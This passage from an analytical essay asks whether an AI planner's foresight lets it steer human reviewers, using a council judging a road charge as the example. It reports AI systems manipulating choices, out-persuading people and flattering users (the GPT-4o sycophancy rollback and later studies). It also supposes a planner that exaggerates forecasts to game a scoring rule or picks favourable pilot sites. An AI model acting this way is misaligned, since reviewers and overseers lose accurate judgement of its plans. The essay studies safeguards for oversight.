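In a statement from his employer, Australia's national science agency CSIRO (2021), Dezfouli described the research as theoretical but its implications as "potentially quite staggering". But the players in the games were working for small sums, and the outcomes mattered little to them. They also made many choices in quick succession, with immediate feedback in two of the games. A council that votes once on a road charge gives a system far fewer opportunities to learn and respond.

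Some later evidence comes from tasks more like review. In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), Li and Yin found that explanations tuned to a model of the decision-maker could make people's decisions better or worse, and that people mostly noticed nothing unusual.

### Persuasion and flattery

AI systems can also change people's minds through argument. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), a preprint from the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford, Hackenburg and colleagues reported that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters. The systems were also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This is strong evidence against the expectation, common a few years ago, that AI would not become much more persuasive than trained people.

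It doesn't quite settle Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which was about persuading people to act against their own interest, because someone who gives to a good cause may be glad they did. Still, a planner that could predict and persuade could choose a plan the council was already inclined to like, then argue for it better than any official could argue against it.

Sycophancy, a language model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, requires less skill than persuasion. It can arise when developers train models on human approval, because people sometimes rate an agreeable answer above a correct one. In the terms of the earlier example, the training selects for V + E, and E includes the pleasure of being agreed with.

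OpenAI withdrew an update for this reason in April 2025. The update made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, noticeably more flattering, and the company began to reverse it within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed this had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The update included several other changes, so the new reward may not have been the only cause.

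OpenAI's review process had not stopped the release. The new model did well on the company's standard tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers. As with platforms that judge their recommendations by clicks, users' immediate reactions concealed a fault that they cared about once they noticed it.

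Sycophancy continued after that withdrawal. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) compared 11 language models with people who had responded to similar requests for advice. The models endorsed the user's actions about 50% more often than people did, even when the user described deceiving or manipulating someone. In experiments with 1,604 participants, those who received sycophantic advice about a personal conflict became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the advice more highly, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

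That last result means that asking reviewers whether they are satisfied with an AI system would not reveal the problem. It also supports Drexler's remark that people keep systems whose results appeal to them.

### An expert reviewer and a real plan

The experiments establish that a system with a model of people's choices can steer those people in narrow tasks, and there is good evidence that training on approval can produce flattery. The claim that a planner could exploit an expert reviewer of a real plan is an inference from these results. None of the experiments tested experienced officials who had weeks to examine a plan, had colleagues who disagreed with them, and would have to defend the plan in public.

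Court prediction supports the inference less than it first seems to. Justices are experts and models forecast most of their votes, but much of that accuracy comes from facts that a planner can't change. Knowing that a councillor's party opposes road charges helps to predict her vote, but it doesn't help the planner choose between two drafts of the same charge. For that, the planner has to know how changing the draft would change her approval. This is a treatment effect, and models that predict people's answers well can still estimate such effects poorly.

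Suppose a model uses only party membership to predict nine councillors' votes on 50 past proposals, and gets 80% right. It would predict the same vote for every version of the road charge. Another model might get only 70% right but detect that two members care strongly about disabled drivers. The second model would be far more useful for drafting an acceptable plan, and also more capable of exploiting those members' errors. The first model's higher accuracy would therefore be of little use to a council trying to judge how easily it could be exploited.

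Data are scarce too. Reward models learn from large numbers of comparisons, and Dezfouli and colleagues had hundreds of people playing the same game, but a city council votes on a road charge perhaps once in a decade. A planner could also use votes on parking or bus lanes, or what it knows about councillors elsewhere, but its estimates become less reliable the more these cases differ from the actual decision.

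However, selection doesn't require a precise model or skill at manipulation. In the example with 1,000 plans, a correlation of 0.5 between predicted and actual approval was enough to add more than a point of error. Expertise doesn't remove this problem if the reviewer's remaining errors are predictable. An experienced transport official may check every cost and still overestimate, in every plan, how many drivers will switch to the train. Plans that depend heavily on that estimate would then tend to win.

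The practical risk therefore depends on how much reviewers' errors differ between the drafts a planner can produce, and how much of that difference the planner can predict. Nobody has measured either for reviewers of this kind. If a council misjudges all versions of a road charge by the same amount, choosing between them can't increase its error. But the risk is considerable if the council misjudges some versions much more than others and the planner has learned which, even when the planner aims only to get its plans approved.

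### Answering questions before the reviewer asks them

Good officials drafting a report for a council already try to predict what its members will ask, and they put the answers in the report. An AI planner could do this more thoroughly. If it expects one councillor to ask what the charge will cost a night-shift nurse and another to ask what happens if revenue falls short, it can calculate both and include the figures. The council can then discuss the answers at its meeting instead of waiting a month for them.

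A planner can also predict confusion in order to prevent it. If it expects most members to read "daily charge" as a charge for each trip, it can add an example of a driver who enters the centre three times and pays once. This helps the members understand the plan without changing it. In Dezfouli and colleagues' trust game, the version trained to equalise earnings also used a model of human choice for a purpose that most players would probably have accepted.

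In the selection example, clearer plans reduce the spread of the reviewer's errors. If the standard deviation of those errors falls from 1 to 0.5, the plan with the highest approval out of 1,000 is worth 2.9 points instead of 2.3, and the reviewer overrates it by 0.7 points instead of 2.3. The city gets a better plan, and the council judges it more accurately. However, the winning plan's approval falls from 4.6 to 3.6, because the reviewer no longer greatly overrates any plan. A council that rewards its planner only for approval would therefore discourage it from explaining its plans clearly.

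## What narrows the gap between planner and reviewer

A council can judge a plan more easily if it is clearly written, but it depends on the planner to write it that way. The foresight gap can also narrow without the planner's help. People's reactions may be so hard to predict that even a very capable planner gains little advantage over its reviewers, and reviewers can do more forecasting of their own.

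### Songs, retweets and families

Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts published the Music Lab experiment in 2006. More than 14,000 visitors to a website could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the songs and bands. The researchers divided the rest at random among eight "worlds", where visitors could also see how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every world began with the same songs, the same kind of audience and no downloads.

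Different songs became hits in different worlds. "Lockdown", by the band 52metro, ranked 26th among visitors who couldn't see download counts, but it came first in one world and 40th in another. The best-liked songs rarely did badly and the least-liked rarely did well, but the others could rank almost anywhere. A forecaster who knew everything about the songs and the audience couldn't have predicted the winner in a particular world, because the worlds differed only in what their first few visitors happened to download. Opinion about a road charge might similarly depend on which complaints residents hear first, and neither the planner nor the council can know that in advance.

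Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, looked for a similar limit on Twitter. They used data on 852 million tweets to try to predict how many retweets a link would get, using only information available before the first retweet. The best model explained 48% of the variation in retweets, and a model that used only the success of the sender's earlier tweets came close. Models that used only information about the link, including its subject and how widely people had shared it before, explained less than 5%.

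Half the variation may have gone unexplained because the model was poor or because retweeting is partly a matter of chance. To separate these causes, the researchers simulated a network of 7 million accounts in which they knew exactly how infectious each item was and who had posted it first. This knowledge explained about 93% of the variation when every item was equally infectious, but only 60% when infectiousness varied by 15% between items. Small errors in that knowledge also lowered the figure. The simulated users were much simpler than real ones, and the models of 2016 couldn't read an article as a language model can now, so nobody knows the exact limit on predicting retweets on Twitter.

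Average outcomes are much easier to predict than individual ones. Martin and colleagues describe an earlier model that explained only a third of the variation between individual tweets, although its average predictions matched the average results almost perfectly. A planner may therefore be able to predict how road charges usually turn out without knowing how they will turn out in a particular city.

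People's lives seem even harder to predict than retweets. In the Fragile Families Challenge, which Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020, 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes for American families when a child was 15, including the child's school grades, the family's material hardship and whether the family had faced eviction. They had nearly 13,000 variables on 4,242 families, covering the child's birth to age nine. The best predictions explained about 20% of the variation in grades and material hardship, and about 5% in the other four outcomes. A simple regression with four variables did almost as well.

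Data on more families or newer methods might have improved the results. But on problems like this one, a reviewer with a spreadsheet can predict nearly as well as the most sophisticated planner.

### Chaos and pinball

Heninger and Johnson argue that chaos limits even a superintelligence. Heninger (2023) gives pinball as an example. Uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits a disk, so an error the size of an atom grows to the size of a disk after 12 bounces. No player, however intelligent, can plan further ahead than that.

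AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) applies the argument about chaos to brains. Where the activity of neurons is chaotic, small errors typically become large in less than a second, so even the most accurate copy of a brain that physics allows would soon stop matching the original. If so, a planner couldn't find the perfect argument for a councillor by testing sentences on a simulated copy of her. It would have to use rules of thumb about how people behave, as people do, though its rules might be better.

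AI Impacts concedes that a lot of behaviour is predictable, partly because some brain activity isn't chaotic. It also compares three games. Most people can play noughts and crosses perfectly, so no computer can beat them. In pinball, nobody can plan far ahead, so a computer could win only through faster reactions or by avoiding the most chaotic parts of the table. In chess, computers are far better than people. The foresight gap can be wide only on problems like chess, which are hard for people but not impossible to work out.

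Barak and Edelman think long-range decisions are more like pinball, where outcomes are hard to predict. They cite Swedish data in which mayors, members of parliament and chief executives had lower cognitive scores than doctors, lawyers and economists, and infer that intelligence matters less in jobs with long horizons. AI Impacts replies that the data would look the same if top jobs also required something else, such as charisma, and people had to trade it off against intelligence. It accepts that a superintelligence's advantage may be smaller than many expect, but does not accept that it is close to zero.

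### How close forecasters are to the ceiling

Forecasting tournaments show how AI systems compare with the best human forecasters, known as superforecasters. Many tournaments use the Brier score. If a forecaster gives an event a probability p, the score for that question is (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't, and the final score is the average over all questions. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

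In October 2025, superforecasters scored 0.081 on the ForecastBench benchmark, where lower is better, and GPT-4.5 scored 0.101, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. By then, language models had overtaken the median member of the public. In July 2026, several AI systems were statistically level with superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

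In *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, Warren Hatch objects that the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, on entirely different questions from those the newer systems answered. Hatch works for Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, but the institute that compared them with the systems also admits that its comparison becomes less reliable over time.

The forecasting platform Metaculus has people and AI systems answer the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports how a team of the best AI systems scored against a team of professional forecasters. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

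| Season | AI team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The difference in the latest season was far too small to be statistically significant. In September 2026 an AI system also won the Metaculus Cup, which is open to everyone, for the first time. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* notes that the human entrants were not necessarily the world's best and that the contest covers only four months.

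AI systems may have caught up with people at forecasting because neither can get much better, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, or they may be about to overtake people. Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* discusses Daniel Reeves's case for the first view. In a 2010 study Reeves co-wrote, prediction markets had errors only 3% smaller than a simple statistical model's on sport, and 6% smaller on film takings.

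Alexander answers that sports leagues deliberately keep teams evenly matched. The markets on sport improved the Brier score by only 0.04 over always answering 50%, whereas professionals on Metaculus improve it by 0.13 on questions mostly about world politics. He puts the chance that AI systems will go far beyond the best people at about 70%. He roughly estimates that if skilled forecasters gave a 50% chance to an event that will happen, the best possible AI system would give it between 54% and 62% on average.

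Few councillors are superforecasters, so a planner at that level would already have a considerable advantage over most of them. But tournament questions are mostly about whether something will happen, while a council needs to know what will happen if it approves a plan. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them around late 2025. Experts there expect gradual improvement, but a year later they thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters on these questions.

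Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead. Cities that adopt a road charge probably have worse traffic than cities that don't, because they adopt it in response to congestion. A forecaster could therefore be right to predict heavy traffic in cities with a charge, even though the charge reduces traffic. Vivalt's results are more encouraging on this point, because the models in her study forecast the effects of measures that researchers had tested in experiments.

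### A plan that unfolds in rounds

A road charge sets off several rounds of reaction. Some drivers stay at home, others return because the roads are emptier, shops change their opening hours, and bus companies change their routes. If the planner predicts each round correctly 90% of the time and the reviewer 80%, their chances of getting all k rounds right are 0.9ᵏ and 0.8ᵏ.

| Rounds (k) | Planner | Reviewer | Gap in points |
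|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 80% | 10 |
| 3 | 73% | 51% | 22 |
| 6 | 53% | 26% | 27 |
| 10 | 35% | 11% | 24 |
| 20 | 12% | 1% | 11 |
| 40 | 1% | 0% | 1 |

The gap is widest at six rounds. Over one round the reviewer predicts nearly as well as the planner, and over forty both are almost certain to make at least one mistake. A planner's foresight is therefore most dangerous to a council in plans of medium length. But the planner's relative advantage keeps growing with more rounds. At 20 rounds it is about ten times as likely as the reviewer to get everything right, which would matter to someone who could try hundreds of plans and needed only a few to succeed.

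These figures assume that the rounds are independent and equally hard. If a planner that understands the city well tends to be right in every round, its accuracy falls more slowly and the gap lasts longer. The figures also assume that a forecast fails if any round is wrong, although many plans can survive a mistake about shop hours.

The limit on the planner's accuracy matters most. If the planner could reach 99% per round while the reviewer stayed at 80%, the gap between them would peak at 82 points after about 15 rounds. Shared limits protect the reviewer only if they keep the planner well below 99%.

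Finally, the model assumes that everyone forecasts all the rounds at the start. If the council can stop or change the plan after each round, it only has to forecast one round at a time, and the gap is 10 points each time. This supports Drexler's preference for small steps that people can revise, provided the early steps don't commit the city to the later ones.

### Choosing plans that are easy to predict

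A planner can also avoid the rounds it can't foresee. One commenter on Heninger and Johnson's essay argued that an AI system asked to solve a problem would propose plans that don't rely on predicting unpredictable things. Another, replying to *You can't predict a game of pinball*, argued that the more someone can control an outcome, the less they need accurate long-range forecasts. For example, a city could adjust its road charge every month until traffic has fallen by a fifth. The planner then wouldn't need to know in advance how drivers would respond to each price.

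Choosing predictable plans may help or hurt the reviewer. Suppose the planner finds a six-round plan for which it can predict reactions correctly 97% of the time in each round, giving it an 83% chance of getting all six right. If the reviewer still predicts only 80% correctly per round, the gap grows from 27 points to 57. If the plan is simple enough for the reviewer to reach 95%, the gap shrinks to 10. A council could therefore ask for plans whose effects its own staff can forecast, even if the planner expects slightly better results from a different plan.

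### People who know that someone is modelling them

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued, in what became known as the Lucas critique, that patterns in past data can break down when a government bases its policy on them, because people's behaviour depended partly on the policy they expected. For example, high inflation had often gone together with low unemployment. But if a government lets prices rise to create jobs, workers and firms come to expect the inflation and build it into wages, and the extra jobs disappear.

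A planner faces the same problem if it forecasts the effect of a permanent road charge from a temporary rise in fuel prices, because few people move house over a price they expect to fall.

The critique narrows the gap when the planner's advantage comes mainly from past records, because a councillor who never had those records loses nothing when they become useless. But the gap narrows only because the planner's predictions get worse, and the council still doesn't know what will happen. The planner may also keep its lead if it models people's aims and constraints, which tend to change less than their habits when policy changes. Stockholm's transport model worked roughly this way, so it could forecast the response to a charge the city had never had.

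People can also react to the modelling itself. If a city announces that it will set the price based on a survey, drivers who want a low price have reason to claim that even a small charge would keep them at home. Councillors who learn that a planner predicts their votes from their speeches may say less in public, which would also leave voters less informed. These reactions make people harder to predict only if they know roughly how the model uses their behaviour, and a planner that expects them can allow for some of them.

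### A second forecaster

A council can get a forecast from a system that has no part in the plan. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking one such system, from the company FutureSearch, whether Americans would catch half as many respiratory infections by 2040. In five minutes, for $8, it put the chance at 7% and cited 212 sources. A rival system, Preseen, gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10%. Human superforecasters can charge over $10,000 and take a week, according to Hindustan Times. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that the British government has already used another AI forecasting company, Mantic.

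If a second forecaster raised the reviewer's accuracy from 80% to 85% per round, the widest gap in the earlier table would fall from 27 points to 16.

Forecasters can agree and still be wrong. AI forecasting systems usually consist of a well-known language model and a program that guides its research, so the council's forecaster and its planner may share a model and make the same mistakes. Adding more systems does not reliably fix this. Wilson found that a team of all 274 AI systems in the summer tournament scored −12.1 against the professionals, far worse than the team of the best ten. Someone could also plant false information where forecasting systems will look for it, as commenters on Astral Codex Ten pointed out.

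Reviewers also have to be willing to believe the answer. Alexander asked two AI systems about the chance of a US-China treaty to slow down AI, which people in his movement are working towards. They gave 1% and 2.2%. He decided that such systems probably weren't reliable on this question, and admitted that he had rejected their advice the first time it really challenged him. He may have been right about the question, but a council that has spent years on a road charge could use the same excuse to dismiss a forecast it doesn't like.

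An AI system can also help reviewers make their own forecasts. In a second study, Lippert and colleagues asked volunteers from a university's pool to forecast the results of a behavioural experiment. Those who could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4 made significantly more accurate forecasts. GPT-4 had matched a large group of experts on a similar task, so the volunteers had access to good advice. The study doesn't show whether they could have recognised bad advice, or advice from a system with a stake in the answer. If a council's only assistant is the planner, the council's forecasts may improve on most questions but become less independent where the planner is wrong.

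Combining human and model forecasts worked well in the *Nature* study. It should help more if council members write down their own forecasts before they see the system's, because once they have seen those, their errors will tend to resemble the system's.

### Correcting predictions with a small experiment

A real survey can correct simulated polls, and it can also correct forecasts of a measure's effects. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* studies randomised trials in which a model predicts everybody's response but researchers measure only some people's. Suppose a city sends a leaflet about better buses to a random half of 20,000 residents. A model predicts how each resident will rate the road charge, and the city surveys 500 randomly chosen people in each half.

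| | Effect of the leaflet |
|---|---|
| Predicted, all 20,000 residents | +7 points |
| Predicted, the 1,000 people surveyed | +8 points |
| Measured, the 1,000 people surveyed | +4 points |

The model overstates the effect by 4 points among the people surveyed, so subtracting 4 from its prediction of 7 points for all residents gives a corrected estimate of 3 points. Because the city chose whom to survey at random, such estimates are right on average even if the model is bad. A good model also makes them more precise than estimates from the survey alone.

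The method only works for measures that the city can give to some people and withhold from others, such as a leaflet or perhaps a discount on bus tickets. It can't test abolishing all parking in the centre, because that would apply to every driver. The council would also have to run the trial on the version of the measure it means to adopt, because a correction for one leaflet may be wrong for another.

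### Forecasts on the record

A council can require the planner to state its forecasts as probabilities before the vote, and then score them. The Brier score rewards honesty as long as the forecast doesn't affect the result. If the planner believes that an event has a 70% chance, it can expect a score of 0.21 by saying so and a worse score of 0.25 by claiming 90%. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule.

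A score means little without many forecasts. Suppose a planner assigns a 90% probability to events that happen 80% of the time. After ten independent forecasts, there is a 38% chance that at least nine have come true, so its 90% figure will often look accurate. After a hundred, the chance that at least ninety have come true is below 1%.

Few cities introduce more than one road charge. A council can ask for many small forecasts about one plan, such as monthly revenue and the number of cars at each entrance, but these will often be right or wrong together. Long-range forecasts are even harder to check. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) notes that they allow few rounds of predicting, checking and improving, and that habits which work over a few months may fail over decades. A good record of forecasting next month's traffic is therefore weak evidence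 that a planner can predict where people will live in 20 years.

One way round this is to test the planner on past events. Developers of AI forecasters already give their systems old data and ask them to predict events that have since happened. They can repeat the test as often as they like because the system keeps no memory of earlier attempts. A council could ask its planner to forecast the results of Stockholm's charge from documents written before 2006. However, a language model's training data probably includes those results, so researchers would need a model with no knowledge of anything after the chosen date.

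The choice of questions also matters. Hatch warns that a forecast is only as good as its question, and that no leaderboard measures the work of choosing questions that will inform a real decision. A planner that writes its own questions can earn an excellent score by predicting how many cameras it will install, without predicting how voters will react. The council should therefore set the questions itself. It will also never learn whether the forecasts for the plans it rejected were right, so a planner could describe the alternatives to the plan it prefers as hopeless without harming its record.

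### When a scored forecast changes the result

A proper scoring rule can fail to give honest forecasts the best expected score when the forecast influences the outcome, as Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues proved in *Incentivizing Honest Performative Predictions with Proper Scoring Rules* (2023).

Suppose the road charge will face a referendum and the planner publishes a probability p that it will survive. Some voters like to be on the winning side, so the real probability becomes 0.4 + 0.4p. The planner can calculate its expected Brier score for each forecast.

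| Published forecast | Real chance after publication | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 0.250 |
| 67% | 67% | 0.222 |
| 80% | 72% | 0.208 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.200 |

The only self-consistent forecast is 67%, but the planner gets a better score by claiming to be certain. The exaggeration makes the forecast somewhat less accurate, but it also pushes the vote towards a more predictable result, which raises the score by more than the inaccuracy lowers it. The planner might do this without any preference about road charges, simply because developers trained it to get good scores.

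Oesterheld and colleagues show that other scoring rules can solve the problem for yes-or-no questions if there is a limit to how strongly forecasts affect outcomes. Under these rules, the planner's best forecast is as close to self-consistent as the designer wants. But they prove that no rule can do this for questions with more than two possible outcomes, such as whether traffic will fall a little, a lot or not at all.

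Keeping the forecast secret until the outcome is known would remove its influence, but then the council couldn't use it. Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke suggested a compromise in 2017. A randomly chosen share of an AI system's forecasts stays unread until the outcome is known, and the system is rewarded only for those. The planner then gains nothing from influencing people through the forecasts they do read. The council has to make some decisions without the planner's forecast, and enough of them to train or judge the planner. It may make enough decisions about bus timetables to do this, but not about a city's only road charge.

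### Pilots

A pilot replaces some forecasts with observations. If a city tries its charge on a few streets or for a few months, the council can see how drivers respond instead of trusting anyone's prediction. Early results are also good predictors of later ones. Martin and colleagues note that models do much better when they include data on the first retweets, because early success tends to lead to more success. They add that such predictions don't explain how to make something successful in the first place, so a council whose pilot is failing still has to work out what to change.

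Small pilots miss reactions that depend on scale. They can't show, for example, how many drivers will return once a charge on all drivers has cleared the roads. A trial with a few hundred drivers also gives bus companies no reason to add routes and opponents little reason to organise. The results may also depend on where the pilot is run, so the council shouldn't let the planner choose the location. A planner that can predict which district will respond best could make a mediocre plan look excellent without falsifying anything.

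A citywide trial like Stockholm's avoids the problem of scale, but it costs far more and is still a single case. If opinion about road charges spreads the way songs did in Music Lab, a second trial in an identical city could end differently, and only trials in several cities would show how much of the result was luck.

People also know that a trial will end. Stockholm's lasted seven months, long enough for drivers to change their route or try the train. A city can't learn from such a trial whether families will move closer to their work, because hardly anyone sells a house over a charge that may end within months.
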